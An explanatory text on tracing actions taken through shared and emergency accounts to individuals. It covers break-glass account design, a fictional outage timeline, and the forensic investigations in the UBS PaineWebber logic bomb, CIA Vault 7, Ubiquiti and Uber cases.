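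If one person has an emergency account's password and another has its security key, nobody can normally sign in alone. AWS describes this as a common arrangement. A sign-in suggests that both people took part, or that one of them had obtained both items. Investigators have two people to question, but still do not know which one typed a given command. Signing in with a passkey stored on the key requires no password, so the company could give the second person the key's PIN instead.

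An alert shows other people that someone is using the account. Microsoft suggests sending it by email and text message. Email may depend on the sign-in system that has just failed, so at least one alert should go by another route. If the alert arrives quickly, a security officer can phone the emergency room and ask who is using the account. Microsoft's sample alert relies on a regular search of the sign-in log, and the company chooses how often the search runs. If it runs once an hour, the alert may arrive after a 40-minute outage is over.

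Logs stored outside the failed system show what the emergency account did. AWS tells customers to send that account's log to storage in a separate account used for collecting logs. The emergency administrator should not have permission to erase entries there. During a network failure, however, new entries may have to wait on the machine she is using. If she has full control of that machine, she could alter them before the connection returns.

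To record who is at the keyboard, the company can keep a paper register in the safe, where both people sign and write the time, the reason and who will use the account. Paper works without a network, but people can write down the wrong name, and an entry made the next morning is less reliable than one made at the time. The register should also include the incident number. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book on security and reliability, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain that Google links log entries to references such as ticket numbers so that software can check them.

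Session recordings can be as incomplete in an emergency as in ordinary work, so it also helps to know who was present. Barrett and colleagues recommend allowing emergency access only from "panic rooms" with extra physical protection. The company then has a short list of people who could have been in the room.

Microsoft recommends reviewing each use of an emergency account to decide whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the actions matched the purpose. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, teammates usually do the review because they know the work and may notice a colleague repeatedly opening something he does not need. A central team looks for outside intruders, who may leave only one or two odd entries in each team's log. A review can show that an action was unnecessary but still not identify who took it.

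The company should then change any password that people saw and return the key to the safe. Otherwise, the next time someone uses the account, it could be anyone who saw the password during the earlier emergency. Google Cloud advises against automating the change, because the software would need the same top-level privileges and would attract attackers. The reviewers must also look for new accounts, keys and permissions, because a full administrator can create another way in that still works after the password change.

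Regular drills show whether the emergency account works and the alerts arrive. Otherwise, people may discover a fault only in a real emergency. Microsoft calls for a drill at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's internal password manager failed in September 2012, after an email told thousands of employees that a Wi-Fi password had changed. The system had run for five years without an outage, so the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it. During the recovery, staff resorted to opening a safe with a power drill.

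Google Cloud recommends keeping emergency passwords in physical storage instead of a software password manager. A password manager's log gives better evidence of who retrieved a password, but the password manager may be down when the company needs it. A safe has the same problem if the only copy of its combination is in the password manager.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command intended to measure network capacity disconnected Facebook's data centres around the world, and the company's engineers lost both their normal and backup access (Facebook, 2021). A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

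The servers that translate Facebook's web addresses then became unreachable because they were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and all of them did so at once. Many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate depended on those servers. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was down too.

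During the October 2021 outage, Facebook sent engineers to its data centres. The repair took longer because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify, even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees were also locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook's own description of the outage does not mention badges.

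An emergency password would not have helped engineers who had no connection to the machines. A company therefore has to identify everything its emergency access depends on, including the network and the doors. If the doors depend on the network, the company may also lose its electronic record of who entered. A guard with a paper list could still let people in and write down their names.

Facebook had often rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but never its entire backbone network. It still considered slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. It did not describe how it recorded which engineer did what on site, so the case is stronger evidence about access than about tracing actions to individuals.

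### A 40-minute outage

In this fictional example, the company that owns ckpt-reader has one shared emergency account, emergency-1, with full control of its cloud systems. Carol can open the safe that holds the password, and Ben can open a second safe that holds the security key. The certificate that connects the company's sign-in system to the cloud expires at 18:00, while Carol and Ben are both in the office. Erin works on the security team.

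| Time | What happens | Records | Who can be identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:12 | Sign-in fails. Ben confirms the fault and phones Carol. They open the safes. | Phone record, register with both signatures | Ben and Carol, for releasing the credentials |
| 18:12 | emergency-1 signs in. Erin receives a text message and phones the room. Carol says that Ben is at the keyboard. | Cloud log, Erin's note of the call | Ben |
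| 18:12–18:24 | Ben looks for the cause while Carol writes down each action. | Cloud log, Carol's notes | Ben |
| 18:24–18:31 | Carol leaves to find the new certificate. Alice comes in to help, and she and Ben take turns typing. At 18:27 emergency-1 starts copying a checkpoint to an unknown destination. | Cloud log | Nobody, because either Alice or Ben could have typed the command |
| 18:31–18:40 | Carol returns and takes notes while Alice installs the certificate. Normal sign-in works again at 18:40, and Alice signs out of emergency-1. | Cloud log, Carol's notes | Alice |

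The emergency session lasted 28 minutes. Carol's notes identify who was typing for 21 of them, but nothing identifies who was typing for the other seven. The cloud log is equally complete for the whole session, but it records the user only as emergency-1. If Alice and Ben were equally likely to have started the copy, each has a probability of one half.

Carol's notes are good evidence because investigators can compare them with the cloud log. If she wrote "18:15, Ben lists the sign-in settings" and the log shows that operation at 18:15, the two records support each other. An operation in the log but not in her notes would need an explanation. The notes would be much weaker evidence if Carol and Ben had planned the theft together.

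The 600 GB checkpoint takes eight minutes to copy, so the transfer would still have been running when Carol returned. She might not have noticed it, because she was watching Alice install the certificate. Investigators who looked only at the copy's finish time, 18:35, could wrongly blame Alice.

During the first 12 minutes, nobody could sign in normally, but people who had signed in before 18:00 might still have had working sessions. The log would generally name them if they used their own accounts. The pipeline could also keep running under ckpt-reader, and anyone who had that account's old key file could still use the account. The sign-in outage therefore does not prove that a request came from the emergency account or from a program.

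The company could have avoided the seven-minute gap by requiring a note-taker in the room at all times and a written entry at each change of typist. Separate emergency accounts would have been better, because Alice would have had to sign in herself. The company could also have given the account fewer permissions. For an expired certificate, AWS suggests granting access only to the account that manages sign-in, and that limit would normally have prevented anyone from reading the checkpoint.

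### Speed and two-person release

Waiting for a second person can prolong an outage. If Ben could have opened both safes, he might have signed in at 18:06 instead of 18:12 and ended the outage six minutes earlier. The delay did this company little harm because its training jobs were still running. In a hospital where doctors could not open a patient's record, a six-minute delay could be far more serious than the risk of theft.

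The larger danger is that the second person does not arrive at all. If each person is available 90% of the time, and only one has the password and only one other has the key, both are available 81% of the time. If three people have the password and three others have the key, the chance that at least one person from each group is available rises to about 99.8%. These figures assume that one person's absence does not make another's more likely, which would be wrong if a storm had closed the roads or the phone network was down.

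Giving more people access also increases the number of pairs who could misuse the account together. With three people for each item instead of one, the number of possible pairs rises from one to nine. The register still records which pair opened the safes, so the company can give six people access without treating them all as equally likely to have used the account.

The second person also has to be free to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing beside her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. They also note that an intruder who can take over one employee's workstation may be able to take over another of the same type and so supply both approvals. Requiring two people to open physical safes makes it harder for a remote intruder to impersonate them.

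A reasonable compromise is to let one person release an account that can only repair the sign-in system, with an immediate alert to someone else. The company can require two people to release an account that can read checkpoints, change logs or create other administrators. If a delay could endanger someone's life, one person should be able to act alone and explain afterwards.

### When emergency access becomes routine

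An emergency account is often quicker to use than the proper process, so people may start using it for ordinary work. AWS lists this as a common mistake, giving the example of staff who make changes directly because the normal pipeline is slower. Barrett and colleagues also warn that emergency access can become routine. These warnings rest on the experience of two large technology companies and include no figures, so they do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

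A company can measure the problem by comparing emergency sign-ins with its records of drills and outages. With two accounts and a drill on each every 90 days, it should expect about eight drill sign-ins a year. If it also had one real emergency and one theft, one in ten sign-ins would be a theft. If engineers also used an account once a week for convenience, the proportion would fall to one in 62, and the security team would probably take the alerts less seriously.

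Matching each sign-in to an incident number or a planned drill removes most of the harmless ones from the list. A matched sign-in can still be malicious, because a thief could wait for a real outage, as the person who copied the checkpoint at 18:27 may have done. The company still has to review what the account did during the emergency.

Repeated use of emergency access for the same task often means that the normal tools are inadequate. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google teams may review the previous week's uses at a regular meeting, which puts some social pressure on engineers to improve those tools. If people use emergency access every Friday to restart the same job, the company should give them a restricted command for restarting it.

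## Identifying the user of a shared account from other records

A log entry that names only a shared account, such as emergency-1 or ckpt-reader, is rarely the only record of what happened. Whoever used the account usually reached it through other machines and networks that keep their own logs, and investigators can follow those logs back towards a person. They did this in the case of Roger Duronio, a former systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, where about forty people shared one password.

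### The attack on UBS PaineWebber

Duronio resigned on 22 February 2002, angry that his bonus was smaller than expected. At 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March, as the stock market opened, a program began deleting every file on more than 1,000 of the company's computers around the United States. Reporters at the trial put the number at about 2,000. Some branch offices took weeks to recover.

The program was a logic bomb, malicious code that waits for a set condition before doing damage. Keith Jones, the prosecution's computer expert, later described it in a conference talk, Belani and Jones's *Smoke ‘em Out* (2007). It had four parts:

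- The trigger kept checking whether it was a Monday in March, April or May, and 9:30 a.m. or later.
- The payload was a copy of rm, the ordinary Unix command for deleting files, under the name mrm.
- A delivery script copied the bomb to every machine on a list.
- An addition to each machine's startup file restarted the trigger after a reboot.

Only someone acting as root, the Unix administrator account, could have planted the bomb. Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, told the jury that forty administrators could become root with the same password, according to InformationWeek's *UBS Trial Puts Insider Security Threats At Center Stage*. The company's logs could not show which of them was giving commands.

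Adams argued that someone else had posed as Duronio. The company's systems allowed two people to log in with the same username at the same time. According to Network Computing's *Defense* (2006), Adams also said that one password opened both the remote-access system and the servers. Administrators sometimes left root sessions open. An IT manager testified that just after the attack began, she monitored the network from a colleague's computer that was still logged in as root.

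If all forty administrators were equally likely suspects at the outset, the prosecution needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 39 just to raise the probability that Duronio was responsible to one half.

### From root to a home address

Jones joined four kinds of record. The VPN in the table is the encrypted connection employees used to reach the company's network from home.

| Record | Who kept it | Fields |
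|---|---|---|
| Internet-provider sessions | Verizon, Duronio's provider | Username, network address of the home connection, start and end of the session, street address |
| VPN log | UBS PaineWebber | Connection time, employee's username, home network address, company server's address |
| Login records (wtmp) | The Unix server | Username, source address, start, end and length of the session |
| User-switch log (su) | The Unix server | Time of the switch, original username, resulting username |

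An investigator can read these records backwards, starting from the time when someone created or changed part of the bomb:

1. The user-switch log shows which username became root around that time.
2. The login records show when that user had logged in to the server, and from which address.
3. The VPN log shows which employee's username was connected then, and the network address of the home connection.
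4. Verizon's records show which customer had that network address at that time, and where the customer lived.

The first step works only because Unix administrators often log in under their own usernames and then switch to root. If Duronio had logged in directly as root, the user-switch log would have contained no original username.

The match between the second and third records is the weakest. One of the login records in Jones's slides lists the source only as "the VPN gateway", the machine through which remote employees entered the network. Anyone working from home could have logged in from that address, so the investigator has to match the two records by username and time.

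Jones testified that he had followed this trail from Duronio's home connection to the servers for the times when someone created or modified the code.

### Evidence from outside the network

Secret Service agents searched Duronio's home on 21 March 2002, 17 days after the attack. They found the source code for the bomb's trigger on two hard drives from his computers, and a printout of it on his bedroom dresser. Gaudin's *UBS Trial* (2006) reports that the lead agent recognised the letters "mrm" and the test for 9:30 on a Monday.

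Duronio had also bet against the company. Between 5 February and 1 March he spent about $23,000 on 330 put options, which gain value when a share price falls. About 96% of them were on UBS shares. InformationWeek's *Prosecutors* reports that he had never bought a put option before. He bought 187 of them on the last business day before the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002) states that the UBS options were due to expire on 15 March. He therefore needed the price to fall within days, but it did not, and he lost the money.

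Duronio's broker testified that Duronio was angry and had talked about getting even with the company, but admitted under cross-examination that he was not quoting him word for word.

### What the logs could establish alone

The four logs together showed that someone using Duronio's username had connected from his home and become root while the bomb was being built. They could not show who was at the keyboard, but the home connection made it much less likely that a colleague had borrowed his password, since the colleague would also have needed to use Duronio's home network or forge the record of the connection.

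Some of these records could have been forged. According to Bank Systems & Technology's *Defense Witness In UBS Trial Says Not Enough Evidence To Make Case*, Kevin Faulkner, the defence's forensics expert, testified that a root user could edit the login history and the user-switch log. A manager from the company agreed that root could also alter the VPN log with specialised tools.

Nobody at UBS PaineWebber could edit Verizon's records, which makes them the most valuable of the four. But Gaudin reports that the government had no Verizon records for several of the dates when someone planted or changed the code. The records are also weak evidence against forgery when a session is long. One session in Jones's slides runs from 8:24 a.m. to 11:08 p.m., so a false VPN entry at any time in between would have matched it.

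The source code found in the searches connected Duronio's home to the bomb even for the dates without Verizon records. The option purchases in the trading records suggested that he expected the company's shares to fall, and no administrator could have created them by editing a server. The purchases would have been weak evidence alone, because a disgruntled employee might think that his former employer was doing badly, but they were much harder to explain innocently alongside the code and the logs.

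Adams said in his closing argument that investigators had planted evidence. He pointed out that agents found the code on the computers only after taking them away, and that a fingerprint on the printout belonged neither to Duronio nor to the two agents who had handled it. The prosecutor replied that the company, Jones and the Secret Service would all have had to conspire. The fingerprint shows that someone else touched the printout, but it does not explain the trades.

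### The missing files and the other suspect

The bomb had deleted files from the servers, so Jones worked largely from backup tapes. The tapes held 6.5 gigabytes from the central server, which could hold up to 30, though nobody established how full it had been. According to TaoSecurity's *Signs of Desperation from Duronio Defense Team* (2006), Adams compared this to a jigsaw with three-quarters of its pieces missing. Jones answered that he had enough pieces to see the picture, and that "when you add data, you don't subtract data".

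More files would not have erased the trail to Duronio, as Jones correctly said, but they might have contained a second trail that led to another administrator and fitted the attack just as well. Adams made this point by saying that Jones might not see "all the other boats" around the one he had pieced together. A second trail would have lowered the probability that Duronio was responsible, even with the records about him unchanged.

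The defence's main alternative suspect was Charles Richards, another administrator. Gaudin (2006), in *Defense Hammers At Investigator In UBS Computer Sabotage Trial*, reports that examiners found two short strings related to the bomb on one of his computers. They were in swap space, where a computer temporarily stores data from running programs. Richards had helped to restore the network after the attack, which could explain the strings. The forensics company that first examined the evidence thought he was unlikely to have been involved. The Secret Service interviewed him but did not seize his computers.

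The company and its contractor later destroyed hard drives that had belonged to a former colleague of Duronio's. Duronio argued on appeal that this made his trial unfair. The appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Duronio* (McKee, 2009). The trial court had found that the company acted independently of the government and that the defence had not shown bad faith. Still, the company would have done better to keep copies of the drives of everyone it had seriously considered as a suspect. The copies might have cleared the colleague more convincingly than an interview could.

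### The verdict and the cost

In July 2006 the jury found Duronio guilty of securities fraud and computer fraud and acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the sentencing guidelines range, and ordered him to pay the company $3.1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006). The jury did not have to give reasons, so we do not know whether the logs alone would have convinced it.

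The case shows that investigators can trace actions to one person despite a shared password, even to the standard of proof in a criminal court. But the verdict came more than four years after the attack, and Jones spent over three of those years on the evidence. He had 20 backup tapes from the most relevant servers and more than 70 from the branches, of which he analysed 16. Gaudin (2006) reports in *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant* that UBS PaineWebber spent $260,473 on investigative services. That figure excludes the government's own costs.

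The investigators were also lucky. Duronio worked from home, kept the source code after the attack and placed his bets through his own brokers. If he had planted the bomb from a colleague's unattended root session in the office, the user-switch log would have shown the colleague's username, and Verizon would have had no connection from his home to record.

### A law firm and its absent administrator

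In the same talk, Belani and Jones described a case in which investigators first found the wrong person's name. On 18 March 2005, a lawyer could not upload a document because his firm's document system was full. It contained 500 GB of music, videos and pirated software, all stored under the profile of the system's administrator, whom they called Joe.

Joe's holiday from 7 to 21 March did not by itself clear him, because he could have shared his password or connected from elsewhere. Examiners copied his office computer's hard drive and reconstructed its web browsing from the files that browsers save automatically. On 10 March someone had used the machine to search for ways around the document system's licence checks. Someone had also searched for travel to São Paulo, although Joe had gone to Florida.

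A saved page from a second browser showed a Hotmail account in the name tedw1982. That evening the account had sent an email containing Joe's username and password and a link to the software needed to connect. The examiners also found a program for defeating the licence check, created on 11 March. Its listed author was "Ted W", and Ted was the administrator standing in for Joe.

Anyone can type another person's name into a program or an email address, so these labels could have been false. The evidence against Ted was stronger because he was filling in for Joe that week and several separate traces agreed. The examiners identified who had leaked the password, but this did not show who uploaded each file, since anyone who received the password could have done so.

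The case was much cheaper to solve than Duronio's because most of the evidence was on one hard drive. Belani and Jones wrote that it had saved an innocent administrator from dismissal. They also concluded from their cases that logs outside the insider's control were key. That conclusion fits Verizon's records better than the law firm case, where the decisive files were on the machine Ted had been using. He could have deleted them, but apparently did not.

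### Applying the method to the 03:10 copy

Suppose the storage log shows that the 03:10 request for ckpt-reader came from a training machine called gpu-12. The investigators could proceed as follows:

1. They copy the logs and the relevant drives before anyone can alter them.
2. They list everyone who could use the account that night, with an intruder as one more candidate.
3. They find out who was logged in to gpu-12 at 03:10, and which programs were running there.
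4. They trace each login back through the VPN log to a home or office connection.
5. They compare the result with records that the engineers cannot edit, such as those of the building's door system or an internet provider.
6. They repeat this for every candidate, and look for evidence that does not come from logs, such as messages, payments or files on a laptop.

Software can speed up the third step. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) gives example queries that list every key used to log in as root and every root session that began under an ordinary account. A plain text search for "root" would also return many irrelevant lines.

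The fifth step may require help from the authorities. Verizon produced its records under subpoena, and a company investigating on its own may be unable to trace the activity past the VPN log.

### How the chain can break

Matching a shared account's log to other records can identify the wrong person if the systems' clocks disagree. Suppose the VPN log shows that Alice disconnected at 03:08 and Ben connected at 03:09. A copy made through the shared account at 03:10 appears to be Ben's. But if the VPN's clock was three minutes slow, Alice actually left at 03:11 and Ben arrived at 03:12, so only Alice was connected when the copy was made. Investigators can measure the difference between the clocks by finding an event that both systems logged. They also need to check for different time zones and summer time, which can shift a record by whole hours.

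**Shared network addresses.** If thirty employees connect through one VPN gateway, a log that records only the gateway's address does not distinguish them. The same is true of a family sharing a home connection. In another of Belani and Jones's cases, an attacker reached a retailer's card-processing system through the wireless network of one of its shops. From the address, investigators could tell only that the attacker was near the shop. They used directional antennas to try to find the person, but the retailer's investigation ended without a prosecution.

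When two sessions under one username overlap, matching records by username and time may not show which session an action came from. UBS PaineWebber's VPN reportedly allowed such sessions. Giving each session its own number solves this if the system attaches that number to later commands. *Schulte Trial Transcript* describes a server log that did this in the CIA case.

Every record used to trace an action to a person has to cover the date of that action. If the company keeps login records for a year but VPN logs for 30 days, it can trace a file copy made two months ago to a username but not to a house. The person who built the logic bomb worked on it for months before the attack, so the important entries may be much older than the damage.

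**Logs that a suspect can edit.** Faulkner's objection applies whenever the suspects are administrators. Keeping a central log beyond their control resolves most of the problem, but that log will also lack any entries that a suspect prevented the machine from creating.

### Recognising people by their behaviour

When every log contains the same account name, the people who use it may still be distinguishable by their habits, such as typing speed, preferred commands and coding style. *PromptPrint* (2026) extends this idea to the prompts people write for AI language models.

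*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) addresses a problem close to that of shared accounts: detecting a change of player within one account in an online battle game, where people sometimes lend their accounts to more skilful players. The method compares an account's play over successive periods and flags unusual changes, but it does not identify the new player. It detected eight of ten controlled test accounts. With so few accounts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The method also flagged 15 other accounts, but the researchers could not verify how many of these were false alarms.

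Typing rhythm could point to an individual, since software can compare how long someone holds each key with an earlier sample. But people's typing may change. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) notes that its authors knew of no published work on how the accuracy of some leading newer models for fixed text, such as a password, changes as the sample ages.

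Even a good test would leave considerable doubt. Suppose a test recognises the right typist 95% of the time and wrongly matches 5% of other people. A match with Alice would have an L of 19, so the probability that she was the typist would be only 0.56 with sixteen candidates. If the company also tested the other fifteen engineers, and their results were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false match among them.

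Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, found that research on identifying programmers relies heavily on a few datasets and concentrates on closed-world tests, in which the true author is always one of the candidates. A program that must use coding style to match a script to one of sixteen engineers will pick one of them even if an intruder wrote it.

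A dishonest colleague may also imitate someone else. *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) notes that insiders who take over a colleague's credentials often know the organisation well enough to mimic normal behaviour. An engineer using ckpt-reader could imitate Alice by running a script she wrote. The storage log doesn't record typing rhythm, so the company would have to capture it beforehand, for example through a session broker. Investigators could then use a match to decide whose laptop and VPN records to examine first, but they would still have to examine everyone else's.

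## Investigations hampered by shared passwords and false session names

When investigators of a data theft find that staff shared a password, the sharing may have helped the thief, delayed the discovery, hidden the culprit or made no difference. Public records of thefts from the CIA, the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti and the ride-hailing company Uber are detailed enough to distinguish some of these effects.

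### The CIA's missing year

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which became known as Vault 7. The agency called this its largest ever data loss. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a partly redacted internal CIA review, concluded that an employee had taken the material in spring 2016. It came from DevLAN, the network where the agency's programmers wrote the tools.

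The task force found that DevLAN users "shared systems administrator-level passwords". Among other lapses, it found that users could read old data indefinitely, that the agency had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives, and that most sensitive tools were not kept separate from one another. DevLAN still met every agency requirement then in force. No single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure, so nobody was accountable when one was insecure.

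The agency learned of the loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force attributed this delay to a lack of user activity monitoring (software that records what each person does) and thorough server auditing, not to the shared passwords. Separate passwords would not have revealed the theft if nobody was examining the logs. An alert about unusually large copies might have revealed it the same day, even if the alert named only a shared account.

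The lack of monitoring also left the CIA unsure how much data it had lost. Its task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Individual passwords would not have narrowed that range unless the agency had also recorded which files were copied.

### The evidence against Joshua Schulte

Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had been one of DevLAN's administrators. *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), a transcript from his first trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, contains testimony by Patrick Leedom, the prosecution's computer expert. Much of Leedom's testimony concerns a server that ran several virtual machines, programs that behave like separate computers. One held Confluence, the programmers' internal website for sharing documents.

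On 16 April 2016, administrators changed the passwords for the server and the Confluence machine. They deleted the old SSH keys from the Confluence machine but left Schulte's key on the server, so he could still log in there as root without the new password.

This mistake kept his access open, but his use of the key also helped investigators identify him. If the login had used the root password, they would have learned only that someone knew it. When Schulte's key was used on 15 April, the server logged the key's fingerprint, a short identifier that matches only that key, and the network address of a virtual machine on his workstation. The password "KingJosh3000" protected Schulte's private key and was different from the server's root password, which had been "My Sweet Summer".

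The server gave the 15 April session a unique number ending in 766 and logged that number beside every command typed in it. Leedom found no record that the session had closed, so he attributed commands logged with the same number on 18 April to the 15 April login.

Someone had removed those commands from the server's log. Leedom recovered them from file slack, the unused space after the end of a file, where older contents can survive. The last command before a gap in the log was one that opened the log in a text editor, which he took as a sign of deliberate deletion. He also found traces on Schulte's workstation, including one of the same commands and its output, from 6:37 p.m. on 18 April. To forge this evidence, someone would have had to plant matching fragments in unused disk space on both computers.

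The records precisely identify a key, a machine and a session, but not the person at the keyboard. Leedom tied other root logins on 18 April to Schulte only by his workstation's network address. This is weaker evidence, because anyone at that workstation would have had the same address. The session left open since 15 April has a similar weakness, because if Schulte had walked away without locking his screen, a colleague could have typed into the session without knowing the password to his key.

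The same court's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022), a transcript from the second trial, contains Leedom's account of the theft itself. On 20 April, he testified, Schulte did the following:

1. He returned the Confluence machine to a snapshot, a saved copy of its earlier state, which the administrators had made just before they changed the passwords. This restored his old administrator access.
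2. He copied a backup file dated 3 March, the source of the material that WikiLeaks published.
3. He deleted log files from the server that ran the virtual machine.
4. After a little over an hour, he returned the Confluence machine to its current state, which erased everything it had recorded in the meantime.

The administrators had made the snapshot in case the new passwords caused problems. The old password still works on older copies of the machine, so an organisation that replaces a shared password also has to control who can restore those copies.

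### The argument that many others had access

Schulte acted as his own lawyer at the second trial. He told the jury that hundreds of people had access to the material and that any of them could have stolen it.

The argument that many people could read the files is weaker once the logs are examined, because far fewer people could have produced the log entries. For the 15 April login, an impostor would have needed Schulte's private key, its password and a connection from his workstation. DevLAN also had no connection to the internet, so an outsider could not simply have broken in remotely. The defence therefore had to make it plausible that someone had impersonated Schulte, which is a much narrower claim.

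Investigators can also fix on one suspect too early and notice only the evidence that fits him. Leedom testified that the team examined every device on the network and began with all the administrators, partly because an intruder might have taken over one of their accounts. He did not look at Schulte's own material for at least a few weeks. He said that only Schulte's activity kept standing out from what was normal on the network. This is a reasonable answer to the concern, but Leedom was a prosecution witness, and the method would miss a thief whose copying looked like routine work.

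Schulte's more technical objection was that logs of the type deleted did not record what Leedom claimed, and he wanted to show the jury real examples. The prosecutor replied that the files were gone, so Leedom was describing what such files would normally contain. The deletion is evidence that someone wanted to hide something, but nobody can use the missing logs to show what they contained.

In March 2020 the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and of lying to the FBI but could not agree on the charges about the theft. The second jury convicted him on all nine counts before it in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered convictions for child sexual abuse images.

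There is no good evidence that the shared passwords caused the first jury's deadlock. The verdict contained no reasons, and the trials differed in other ways. Schulte had lawyers at the first trial but represented himself at the second, where he complained that the prosecution had substantially reworked Leedom's presentation. The shared passwords probably gave investigators more people to consider, and they gave the defence an argument, but investigators still tied the administrator sessions to Schulte's key and workstation.

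### Ubiquiti and the renamed sessions

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at Ubiquiti with administrator access to its cloud systems, downloaded gigabytes of the company's confidential data in December 2020 while interviewing for another job. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, a 2023 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, states that he changed "session file names" to make it look as if coworkers were responsible. Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, reports that he renamed 18 sessions.

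Sharp also applied one-day retention to certain AWS logs, according to court documents quoted by SecureWorld, a security news site. Each entry would disappear after a day, so a company that took a week to notice the theft would find almost nothing in those logs from the night it happened.

Sharp also worked on the team repairing the damage. In about January 2021, while on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused, he published some of the files. A member of such a team may learn what colleagues have found and steer them away from it. The company could have reduced this risk by first excluding everyone with access to the credentials used in the theft, although that might have ruled out most of the people who understood the systems.

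The sources differ on whether he used shared credentials or his own. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, the 2021 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says he used credentials "to which he had access" as the company's cloud administrator, which could describe either. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* says his employer had assigned him the credentials, which suggests a personal login.

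Darknet Diaries gives a more detailed but dramatised account, in which Sharp logged in to AWS as himself and retrieved a key that gave access to the company's other credentials. He logged out at 3:16 a.m., and at 3:18 someone behind a VPN logged in with that key. Later that month he browsed the company's source code on GitHub, a code-hosting service, under his own name. A minute later he returned through the VPN with a shared account that could read every project.

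The podcast's version better explains the false names, because renaming sessions to implicate colleagues is pointless unless those colleagues could have used the same credentials. Most likely, his own login gave him access to more powerful shared credentials, but the prosecutors' press releases do not establish this.

The two-minute gap would have been useful evidence. If a stranger's login were equally likely at any minute of the day, the chance of it falling in the two minutes after a given logout would be about one in 700. With many employees, someone will often have logged out shortly before any event, but that is less likely at three in the morning, when few people are online. However, an intruder on Sharp's laptop could have produced the same gap by waiting for him to finish.

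Investigators identified Sharp through records he could not edit. He had hidden his home network address behind the VPN service Surfshark, but a brief internet outage at his house exposed it while he was copying data. Payment records showed he had bought the VPN subscription in July 2020. When FBI agents confronted him, he claimed that someone else must have used his PayPal account. Internet provider records also helped investigators identify the culprit in the Duronio case.

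The prosecutors' press releases give no indication that investigators believed the false session names or that any colleague lost a job over them. Agents searched Sharp's home on 24 March 2021, about three months after the theft. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, so a jury did not decide whether the outage and the payment record were enough to convict him. The court sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution.

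If the altered names were AWS role session names, a source identity set by the company's login system would have been harder to falsify. It would not have helped trace the copying from GitHub, which keeps its own logs.

After the search, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown hacker had gained root access to the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell by about 20% in two days, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. The company could have rebutted the story more easily if it had been able to match every administrator session to a person.

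### Uber's single key

In a 2018 complaint, *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc.*, the United States Federal Trade Commission alleged that until about September 2014, Uber let all its programs and engineers use a single AWS access key with full administrative rights over all the data in the company's Amazon storage. Uber settled, so no court tested the allegation.

An Uber engineer had posted the key publicly on GitHub. On about 12 May 2014 an intruder used it to open a file with more than 100,000 drivers' names and licence numbers. Uber did not discover the breach until September.

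The FTC's complaint concerns Uber's security and what Uber told its customers about it. It contains no allegation that Uber failed to trace an action to a person, but we can infer some of the effects a single key would have on a log. Every entry for the storage would contain the same key identifier, whether the request came from a billing program, an engineer or the intruder. The possible sources of a suspicious read would include every engineer, everyone who had seen the public post, and every program that someone might have altered.

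Other log fields could still have narrowed down who or what made a request. An unfamiliar network address would point to an outsider, and a particular server's address to the programs that ran there. The FTC gave an approximate date for the 2014 intrusion and said that the intruder opened one file, so some record of it evidently survived. The complaint therefore does not establish that investigation was impossible.

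The single key made a leak more damaging, but it is less clear that it hindered attribution. If each program and engineer had used a separate key with limited rights, the intruder might have got only a small part of the data. Uber could also have identified the leaked key from the identifier in the log and replaced it without interrupting every other program.

That remedy did not prevent the second breach. In October and November 2016, two years after Uber stopped using one key for everything, intruders found another key in a private GitHub repository. They used it to download 16 files containing about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber learned of the breach when one of the intruders demanded money.

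The intruders said they had entered Uber's GitHub repository with passwords exposed in earlier breaches of other companies. Uber's engineers had individual GitHub accounts, but the company neither prevented them from reusing passwords nor required a second factor to log in. If GitHub logged the intruders' visits under the engineers' usernames, a reader of the log might have suspected engineers who had only reused a password.

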